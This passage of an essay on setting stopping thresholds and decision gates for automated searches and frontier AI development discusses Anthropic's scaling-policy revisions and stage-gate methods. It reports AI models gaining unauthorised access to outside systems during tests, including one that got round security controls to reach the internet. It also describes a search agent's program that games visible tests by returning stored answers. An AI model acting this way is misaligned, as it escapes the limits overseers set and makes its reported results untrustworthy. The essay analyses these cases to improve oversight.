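Finally, an amendment rule sets who may change a threshold and when the change takes effect. Without such a rule, a company can obey every threshold by changing it just before it applies. Under Anthropic's rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. The rule leaves open whether a new threshold applies to models already in training.

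### The argument for deciding beforehand

The argument for fixing thresholds in advance is that doing so limits two problems. People who have invested in a project tend to keep funding it after it starts to fail, and people who choose a threshold after seeing the results can fit it to them.

Psychologists call the first tendency escalation of commitment. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of reducing it. Participants chose one of a drinks company's two products for extra marketing money, learned that it had done badly, and then divided a second budget between the two. Setting minimum targets in advance reduced how much participants gave to the failing product. So did telling them that others would judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out, and so did making failure less threatening. All of these measures reduce the need to justify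 an earlier choice.

Managers were harder to influence. In an experiment, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked practising managers whether to continue with a failing new product. Better information at the time of the decision did little to weaken their commitment, and some managers who had a stopping rule overrode it. Giving the decision to someone who had not launched the product was more effective. A written threshold is therefore a weak safeguard if the people who ran the search also decide whether it applies. Both experiments used hypothetical products, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real company.

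Loosening a threshold slightly after seeing the results can remove most of its protection. The firm with the invoice-reading program needs 95% accuracy, so it accepts at most four errors in 200 fresh invoices. A program whose true accuracy is just below 95% has about a 3% chance of passing. Suppose the program makes seven errors, and the firm decides that this is acceptable because 96.5% still sounds good. If the firm would accept any result up to seven errors, a program whose true accuracy is just below 95% has about a 21% chance of passing.

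Medicine provides evidence on a larger scale. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by one US institute. Around 2000, investigators began registering their trials publicly, which meant naming the main outcome before they had results. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

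This comparison has no control group, and other things changed over the same decades. For example, standard care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half could have reported success, close to the earlier rate. The freedom to choose therefore probably explains a substantial part of the difference.

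An automated search offers at least as much freedom, because a team can choose among hundreds of saved versions, several test sets and several ways to average the scores. There are also statistical reasons to fix the stopping rule in advance, such as the effect of repeated checks.

### The commitment that Anthropic removed

The best-known argument against binding thresholds comes from Anthropic, which had adopted them. A pre-2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model if either the model was far enough below the policy's capability thresholds, or Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and tested the model again. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement the safeguards before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0,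 which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, point out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless read the policy as a binding promise, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

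Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so one company's pause may not reduce it. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

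A different reason concerns honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that this gave the company an incentive not to declare a crossing, which could have misrepresented the risk. A threshold with severe consequences can distort the measurements compared against it, just as a reward can distort a search.

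Anthropic also argues that nobody can yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need. It found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. A commitment made too early could direct money and staff to the wrong protections.

Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept the existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals, which the company calls ambitious but achievable, and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in limited circumstances, including when it has a clear lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model, or when there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic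 risk.

### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old commitment, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and might have prompted governments to solve the collective action problem. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable while defending the deployment would attract less attention than a pause.

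They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can keep risks low, it should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have kept more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Under the new system, Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

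Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy closely. They would rather a company admitted its constraints than retained a commitment it will not honour, and they value the new reports on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

The collective action argument is weak for most automated searches. A competitor's behaviour does not affect whether an invoice-reading program works, so a firm that stops a search because the score is faulty does not make anyone less safe. The honesty argument applies much more widely. An engineer who knows that reporting an exploit will end a year's work has a strong reason to call it a bug.

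Two remedies keep the threshold in place. One is to make the first consequence of crossing it mild, such as a short hold while someone collects specified evidence. The other is to have the measurement done by people who lose nothing if the search stops.

### Thresholds that go stale

A test *saturates* when nearly every candidate gets the top score, so it no longer separates good candidates from bad. A threshold based on that test may then stop working even though no one has changed the threshold. Suppose a team agrees to hold a program if the gap between its visible and hidden test pass rates exceeds five percentage points. If both sets of tests become so easy that every version passes at least 99% of each, the gap can never exceed one point. The program will then appear to meet the criterion even if it often fails on harder inputs.

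The same thing happened with Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research, which are harder to measure. In October 2024, the company stopped relying on prespecified tests because its most accurate tests changed often and a fixed set might miss new risks. Instead, it required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

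The company has kept revising the replacement:

| Version | When a model or the company meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A higher level covers dramatic acceleration of AI progress. |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The doubling must be in the overall progress of AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. |
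| 3.4 (July 2026) | A constant or slowing rate of progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version in December. Under this version, a company meets the threshold if its models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

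On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction.

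METR, an outside non-profit that assesses risks from AI models, found the question no easier when it reviewed Anthropic's position as of July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

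This history supports Anthropic's point that a precise threshold can be wrong or impossible to measure. It also shows the drawback of leaving the definition open, which is that every revision gives the company another chance to decide what counts. The threshold for an ordinary search is easier to keep current because engineers can rerun saved programs. When a test saturates, they can score 20 earlier programs on its replacement and set the new threshold to hold back every program that the old criterion would have held back before the test saturated. They should also record each test's purpose so that later staff can recognise when the test no longer serves it.

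### What triggered the pauses of summer 2026

Two leading developers paused part of their training in 2026. The pauses are a natural test of whether published thresholds lead companies to stop.

OpenAI's pause followed an internal test in which several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning.

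OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. An outside partner had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test. Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

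No published threshold appears to have triggered either pause. In its account, Anthropic attributes its decisions to the incidents and does not mention crossing a threshold in its scaling policy. Nolan likewise links OpenAI's pause to the Hugging Face breach. Axios notes that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. Anthropic's current policy allows such decisions, since the company promises to "strongly consider" pausing even where its formal commitments do not apply.

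The companies were more specific about the conditions for restarting. Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning after adding software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It kept some environments closed until staff could review them by hand or install a newer version. It had used a similar approach in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

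The pauses show that companies can stop without a predefined threshold. But they stopped only after their models had entered other people's systems, and a threshold for research ability would not have caught a misconfigured test environment. Stopping criteria should therefore cover events as well as scores. A team could agree beforehand to halt a run if the agent reaches a system outside its permitted environment, whatever its test results.

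OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. According to Nolan, its new monitoring tools alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the model if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time, so the pause does not depend on a manager's willingness to interrupt a valuable run. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the summer's changes but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

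Later delays have followed both patterns. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet without permission. In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. The announcement came 20 days after the company disclosed that it had met its research threshold, but Lotz's report gives general safety and security concerns as the reason and does not mention the threshold.

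Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A fixed wait cannot saturate as a test can, and anyone with access to the company's records can check whether it was observed. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier, so the rule requires the disputed judgement earlier rather than avoiding it.

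### Official requirements

The collective action argument would be much weaker if rules applied to every developer. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, and limit the speed of AI development.

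The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers predefined criteria in more detail than any other existing arrangement. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable risk levels for each of their most capable models, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may continue only if they judge the risks acceptable under their criteria. They must also keep a log of changes to their safety framework and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

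The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. According to Amodei, Anthropic already lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and the accord advocates similar steps across the industry.

The European code still lets companies choose their own thresholds. An auditor can check whether a company followed its criteria, but the check shows little if the company may change those criteria during the run.

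### Tightening at once, loosening later

One compromise between fixed thresholds and free revision is to apply stricter thresholds immediately and looser ones only from the next run. People can then correct a threshold that proves too weak, but they cannot loosen one to make the current result pass.

This difference arises because loosening a rule can raise the chance of accepting a bad result, whereas tightening it cannot if every result that passes the stricter rule would also have passed the old one. Suppose the invoice firm cuts the permitted number of errors from four to two after seeing some results. The chance of accepting a program with a true accuracy just below 95% falls from about 3% to 0.2%, so the firm keeps the protection it planned.

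Tightening the standard also makes good programs fail more often. The chance that a program with 99% accuracy passes falls from about 95% to 68%. The compromise therefore suits decisions in which accepting a bad result does more harm than delaying a good one. Because someone who dislikes a project could keep raising the standard until nothing passes, the outside reviewer should have to approve any change, whether it tightens or loosens the standard.

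Some changes are hard to classify, such as a replacement test that is stricter about dates but more lenient about names. Engineers can apply both tests to saved results, and if any result passes the new test but fails the old one, the change counts as loosening. For a mixed change, the simplest solution is to require the current result to pass both tests until the run ends.

The rule also has to define what counts as a new run, or a team could end a search, lower the threshold and restart from the same program an hour later. A new run should start from a version that passed its last gate under the old threshold, or from the original program if none did.

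In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. It reasonably argued that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Under the compromise, models already in development would have stayed on the three-month schedule, and the longer interval would have applied to the next ones. Anthropic would have had to accept some rushed tests for a little longer, but it would have avoided the suspicion that it moved a deadline because it had missed one.

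The July 2026 revision, version 3.4, is a more important case. It excluded a constant or slowing rate of progress, which made the research threshold harder to meet in at least one situation. It took effect a week before the date of the model assessment in Anthropic's August risk report. The company published and explained the change, so the timing is not evidence of bad faith. But under the compromise, Anthropic would also have judged its existing models by the earlier definition, and readers could have seen whether the revision affected the conclusion.

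A coding search may finish in a day, but training a large model takes months, and a badly chosen threshold could waste much of that time if developers must wait until the run ends to loosen it. They can shorten the wait by scheduling points within a long run at which looser thresholds may take effect, provided that they fix those points before the run starts.

A hidden test that contains the wrong expected answer needs separate treatment, because every correct program will fail it and waiting for the next run to fix it would be pointless. The owner of the proxy can show that the test is at fault by running a trusted program that is independent of the search. If that program also fails and the specification confirms that its output is correct, the outside reviewer can approve an immediate correction and record it as a waiver. If the only evidence against the test is that the search's best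 candidate fails it, the test should stay until the run ends.

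## Turning criteria into a decision to advance, hold or revise

Even with thresholds fixed in advance, a team must still decide what to do when a result meets some criteria and misses others. Companies that develop products and drugs have dealt with this problem for decades. They usually hold reviews, called gates, that each end in a single decision on the whole project.

### Gates in product development

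The best-known system is Stage-Gate, a term that the management researcher Robert Cooper first used in print in 1988. It divides a project into stages, such as building a business case, development and testing, with a gate before each one. Later stages cost more, but managers know more by the time they reach them. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* compares this to stud poker, where the bets grow as players learn more.

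The project team brings to each gate the deliverables the company specified beforehand, such as test results and a financial analysis. Senior managers then judge the project against the gate's criteria. Many companies divide these into must-meet and should-meet criteria. Must-meet criteria are yes-or-no questions, and a single "no" can end the project. Managers score the should-meet criteria and add up the scores. They then choose go, kill, hold or recycle, where recycle means sending the project back for more work. If they choose go, they also commit the money and staff for the next stage and set the date of the next gate.

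Cooper cites a benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms that develop new products used the system. Its popularity is weak evidence that it improves decisions, and Cooper, who owns the trademark in Canada and Europe, has an interest in promoting it.

### A middle zone for undecided evidence

A gate with only go and kill options forces a decision even when there is too little data for one. Drug developers often add a middle zone. *Model-based Drug Development* (Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues, 2007) uses two thresholds for a drug's effect. The minimum value is the smallest effect that would make the drug worth developing, and the target value is the effect its developers hope for.

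Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development*, set out a later version of the rule:

- If the team is confident that the effect exceeds the minimum, go.
- If the team is confident that the effect is below the target, stop.
- If both are true, stop.
- If neither is true, consider further evidence.

*Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues, 2022) describes a cancer trial that used such a rule. Its main measure was the hazard ratio, which compares how fast the disease progresses with and without the drug, so lower is better. The target was 0.68, and the minimum acceptable effect was 0.83. The team would go ahead if the measured ratio was below 0.72, stop if it was 0.86 or above, and consider other evidence if it fell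 in between.

The company can calculate in advance how often such a rule will lead to each decision. Frewer (2018), in *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development*, gives these figures for a trial with the same target and minimum at the drug company AstraZeneca:

| True effect of the drug | Go | Consider | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the target | 67.3% | 22.7% | 10.0% |
| Equals the minimum | 20.0% | 29.7% | 50.3% |
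| None | 2.1% | 9.3% | 88.6% |

AstraZeneca treats a 30% chance of falling in the middle zone as unacceptable, because a rule that is often inconclusive is of little use. A smaller trial widens the zone. With 126 patients whose disease had progressed, a drug at the minimum would fall there 37.2% of the time. Frewer recommends deciding how to resolve such cases, for example by setting criteria for a second measure of the drug's effect.

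An older rule for choosing drug doses specifies exactly what extra evidence to collect. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes this "3+3" rule, in which doctors give three patients the same dose. If none has a serious side effect, they raise the dose for the next group. If two or more do, they stop raising it. If exactly one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and raise it only if none of them has one.

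This wait has a clear purpose and a definite end, but the rule doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. If a dose would seriously harm 30% of patients, doctors following the rule would raise it about 49% of the time. A middle zone therefore needs an explicit threshold and a plan for collecting more evidence.

### Gates that let weak projects through

Many gates stop few projects. In an article on overloaded product pipelines, Cooper reports that managers rarely use the kill option, and that in many of the firms studied nobody intended to end a project once it had started. Cooper also describes "hollow Go" decisions, where managers approve a project but assign nobody to work on it. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product developers' association PDMA, reports that in many firms getting through the gate became an end in itself. These are impressions from experienced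 observers, who give no counts of how often this happens.

Better evidence comes from Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, who examined more than 10,000 clinical trial projects at US companies. They compared each trial's planned and actual completion dates to find unexpected delays. About 31% of projects ended before the next phase. A delay one standard deviation longer than average lowered this termination rate by about four percentage points, although delays were not correlated with independent measures of drug quality. Delays caused by crowding at trial sites had a similar effect, which makes it less likely that firms continued because they had learned something good about the drug.

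The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge throughout the delayed phase. This further supports having people who did not start the search make the decision. It also means a hold can be risky, because waiting may itself make people less willing to give up.

Sometimes the gate lacks the right criterion. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 defence programmes entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies. Good practice is to mature technologies before development begins, but defence policy did not clearly require this.

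Preset rules seem to influence many decisions. In a survey of 101 people in the drug industry by Thömmes and colleagues, about two-thirds said teams always or almost always followed the preset rules for a trial. The sample was not representative, and people may overstate how closely they follow rules.

### What each verdict requires

When an automated search reaches a decision gate, each performance or robustness criterion is met, failed or undecided. For a pass rate, engineers can judge this with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the test results reasonably well. The criterion is met if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, failed if the whole interval is below it, and undecided otherwise.

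*Advance* requires every criterion to be met. An undecided criterion does not count as met, because otherwise teams would gain by avoiding tests that might go badly. An account in the trade magazine The Medicine Maker describes a meeting about a drug with weak early data. Some people wanted to apply immediately for permission to start human trials, partly because another toxicity study might produce more bad results.

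*Hold* requires at least one undecided criterion and no failed ones. Someone must also name the missing evidence and set an expiry date. The engineers should freeze the candidate during the hold, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. If any criterion is still undecided on the expiry date, the company rejects the result, because otherwise a weak result could stay on hold indefinitely.

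A decision to *revise* requires a failed criterion and a diagnosis of what to change. If the proxy rewards the wrong thing, engineers change it. If the proxy is sound but the search is not finding good candidates, they change the search, for example by using another model or starting point. They should not resume the search until they have a diagnosis, because it would probably fail the same way.

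A governance breach invalidates the evidence it affects. If the search team secretly replaced some tests, for example, the results on those tests no longer count, and any criterion that relied on them becomes undecided. The company must then collect the evidence again under the agreed rules.

| State of the criteria | What else the verdict needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All met, including governance | Nothing | Advance |
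| None failed, at least one undecided | Named evidence and an expiry date | Hold |
| At least one failed | A diagnosis that the score is at fault | Revise the proxy |
| At least one failed | A diagnosis that the search is at fault | Revise the search |

A failed criterion takes precedence over an undecided one, because further evidence about the undecided criterion cannot change the decision. Of the nine possible combinations for two criteria, one leads to advance, three to hold and five to revise.

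The UK government's reviews of major projects use a more lenient middle verdict. *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews*, guidance from the country's infrastructure authority, NISTA, allows green projects to proceed but not red ones. Amber projects also proceed, but must meet conditions by agreed dates. This makes sense for a railway, where stopping work is very expensive. A company can usually keep using its old program for another two weeks, so it has much less reason to advance an undecided result.

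NISTA also tells reviewers that the rating "is not a calculation", because every project is different. Abellan and colleagues prefer to use judgement when setting the rule, which a team may then apply automatically to the results. Their approach suits automated searches better, because such searches produce plenty of numbers and the people running them may want a particular answer.

### Why a high score cannot offset a failed robustness check

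Should-meet criteria let strengths make up for weaknesses. In one of Cooper's examples, managers score a project on several criteria, and a total of 65 out of 100 is a pass. Suppose a company rates a program out of ten on its visible pass rate, speed, readability and the gap between its visible and hidden test scores, and the program scores 10, 9, 9 and 0. The total is 28 out of 40, or 70%, so the program passes even though it does far worse on the hidden tests.

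Adding up scores works when the criteria measure separate qualities. Clear code may make up for slow speed, for example. But an exploit both raises the visible pass rate and widens the gap, so the high pass rate is a result of the problem and cannot make up for it. Robustness criteria should therefore be must-meet criteria, and companies can use speed and readability to choose among the programs that meet them.

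Drug developers sometimes rank their measures instead. In one approach Frewer describes, the team looks at a supporting measure only if the main one lands in the middle zone. This would be a bad rule for an automated search. A search that successfully exploits the proxy clearly passes on the main score, so nobody would check its robustness when that check matters most.

Other researchers require every criterion to be met. *Beyond p-values* (2019) proposes that a cancer drug should advance only if its effect is both statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients. In one example, six of 36 patients responded to treatment. The probability that the drug had a positive effect was 95.4%, just above the required 95%, but the estimated response rate of 15.8% was too low to be clinically relevant, so the result was inconclusive. *From Antimicrobial Activity to Topical Translation*,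 a framework for developing skin treatments from natural products, likewise uses predefined criteria at each stage, so favourable individual results are not enough.

### Whether abandoning a project needs a fourth verdict

Cooper's system has a separate kill verdict, as do some trials. *A feasibility trial of a psychological intervention for addressing alcohol problems* uses the verdicts go, modify and stop. The researchers will modify the trial if some results are borderline but the treatment is acceptable and safe. They will stop it if several results fall clearly below their targets or raise major safety concerns.

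The size of a failure in an automated search is a poor guide to whether the project is worth saving. A program that misses its threshold by a wide margin may need only a better set of tests, while one that misses narrowly may have no realistic way to improve. The same failed criterion can therefore lead to revision or abandonment, depending on whether the expected gain from a revision justifies its cost. The person who controls the budget should make that judgment.

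Ending a project at the first failure can also be premature. Serra, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Biomarker-Based Design for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, studied a cancer trial that would check its results after 14 of 27 patients and then either stop or continue with the same kind of patient. They added the option of continuing only with patients whose biomarker, a biological measurement, suggested the drug would work better for them. In simulations, this option led to better decisions than the original design.

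A stronger argument for a fourth verdict is that a project can become pointless without failing any criterion. A company might replace its customer database and no longer need a program to clean the old records. But that has nothing to do with the quality of the result, and the company should act on it without waiting for a gate. Similarly, a company may decide to spend its money elsewhere. In another of Cooper's examples, a company with 16 projects and too few staff put ten on hold to speed up the other six. Those holds were a decision about priorities, so supplying more evidence would not have ended them.

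Three verdicts are therefore enough to judge a result, provided the budget holder can end the project at any time. Since managers rarely use the kill option, the project should also end by default after a set number of failed revisions. A company might allow two and require a new budget request for a third.

### Four possible results for the data-cleaning program

The company with the data-cleaning program has 200 visible tests and 200 hidden ones. Before the search, it set two numerical criteria. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the hidden pass rate must be at least 80%, and the gap must not exceed 10 percentage points. If h is the hidden pass rate and n the number of hidden tests, the lower limit is approximately

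h − 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

For a hidden pass rate of 90%, this is 0.90 − 1.96 × 0.021, or about 86%. The table shows four alternative results at the first gate, before the hidden tests have influenced the search. Later gates would need new tests or a wider margin.

| Visible | Hidden | Lower limit | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 90% | 86% | 2 points | Advance |
| 88% | 84% | 79% | 4 points | Hold |
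| 99% | 71% | 65% | 28 points | Revise the proxy |
| 62% | 60% | 53% | 2 points | Revise the search |

Assume that the company has met its governance criteria in all four cases and that an audit has found no exploit in the programs with gaps of 2 or 4 points.

The program with a hidden pass rate of 90% meets every criterion, so it advances, even though a longer search might improve it further.

The program with a hidden pass rate of 84% may well be good enough too, but its interval runs from 79% to 89%, so the evidence is inconclusive. To settle the question, a team outside the search could write 400 more hidden tests within, say, two weeks. If the pass rate stayed at 84% over all 600 tests, the lower limit would rise to about 81% and the program would advance.

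To reach the threshold, the program must pass at least 331 of the 400 new tests. It has just over a 75% chance of doing so if its true pass rate is 84%, but only about a 9% chance if its true rate is 80%. A program with a true rate of 80% has about a 4% chance of advancing at the first gate, and the second look after a hold raises its total chance to about 6%. The company should include this slightly weaker protection in its plan before the search starts.

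The program that passes 99% of the visible tests fails both criteria. Its hidden pass rate could plausibly be as high as 77%, still below 80%, and chance cannot explain the 28-point gap between its visible and hidden pass rates. The engineers read the code and find that it recognises the visible test files and returns stored tables. They add tests with varied file names and contents, confirm that a trusted program passes them, and restart from a version without the exploit.

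The proxy would have needed repair even without an exploit. The program fails only two visible tests but 58 hidden ones, so the agent can learn almost nothing from the visible score about what remains to be fixed.

The program that passes 62% of the visible tests has not improved for 15 rounds, and the small gap between its scores on the two test sets gives no reason to distrust the tests. But both sets could contain the same mistakes, so an engineer checks the expected tables for ten of the failed tests against the specification. The tables are correct, and the engineer gets eight of the ten tests to pass by editing the program by hand, so the search is missing improvements that are available. The log shows that the agent kept editing the same function for matching duplicate customers. The company therefore starts a new search that requires the agent to try changing other parts of the program.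 If the expected tables had been wrong, the company would have decided to revise the proxy.

A single unmet condition can change the first verdict. Suppose the program again passes 92% of the visible tests and 90% of the hidden ones, but the log shows that an engineer pasted several hidden tests into the agent's instructions in round 30. The program may still be good, but the hidden pass rate no longer measures how it performs on tests the agent has not seen, so the verdict changes from advance to hold until the program has run on 200 new tests. If the audit had instead found an exploit in the program, the company would have to revise the proxy, even with a hidden pass rate of 90%.

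### How the costs of errors should move the thresholds

A gate can advance a bad result or hold back a good one. With a fixed number of tests, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. Under the company's rule, a program needs at least 170 passes in 200 hidden tests to advance. A program with a true pass rate of 85% is good enough, but it would advance at the first gate only about 55% of the time. Lowering the requirement to 165 passes would raise this to about 86%, but a program with a true rate of 80% would then advance more than 20% of the time, up from about 4%.

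The right balance depends on what each error costs. Let B be the cost of advancing a bad result and H the cost of holding back a good one. Advancing has the lower expected cost when the probability that the result is bad is less than

H / (B + H)

If the engineers had no strong expectations before testing, the program with a hidden pass rate of 84% has about an 8% chance of having a true rate below 80%. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the company $5,000. If a bad program would cost $20,000 in corrections, the company should accept a risk of up to 20%, so it should advance the program. If bad records would reach customers' bills and cost $200,000, it should accept a risk of only about 2.4%, so it should hold.

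Drug companies adjust their thresholds for similar reasons. Abellan and colleagues suggest a more lenient threshold when patients have few other treatments, and a stricter one when competitors already have strong data or the next step requires a large investment. AstraZeneca typically accepts a 20% risk of advancing a drug that only just reaches the minimum, and a 10% risk of stopping one that reaches the target. Those figures are for early trials, where a later trial can still expose a mistake. A search result that goes straight into use has no later test to catch a mistake, so its last gate should be the strictest.

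A company can also estimate the costs and test different thresholds in a simulation. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* did this for a cancer drug whose developers planned to continue only if at least 8 of 40 patients responded. Its simulation of the project's expected financial value suggested this threshold was probably too strict.

More evidence reduces both errors. With 600 hidden tests and the same 80% requirement for the lower limit, a program with a true rate of 85% would advance about 90% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% only about 3% of the time. Writing another 400 tests usually costs far less than treating another 400 patients, so a software company can afford to hold borderline candidates more often than a drug developer can.

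The case for raising the ceiling on the gap is weaker. If a program's true pass rate is 90% on both sets of tests, its measured gap will exceed 10 points by chance less than once in 1,000 gates. A higher ceiling would therefore let through almost no additional good programs, but it would let through more programs that overfit the visible tests.
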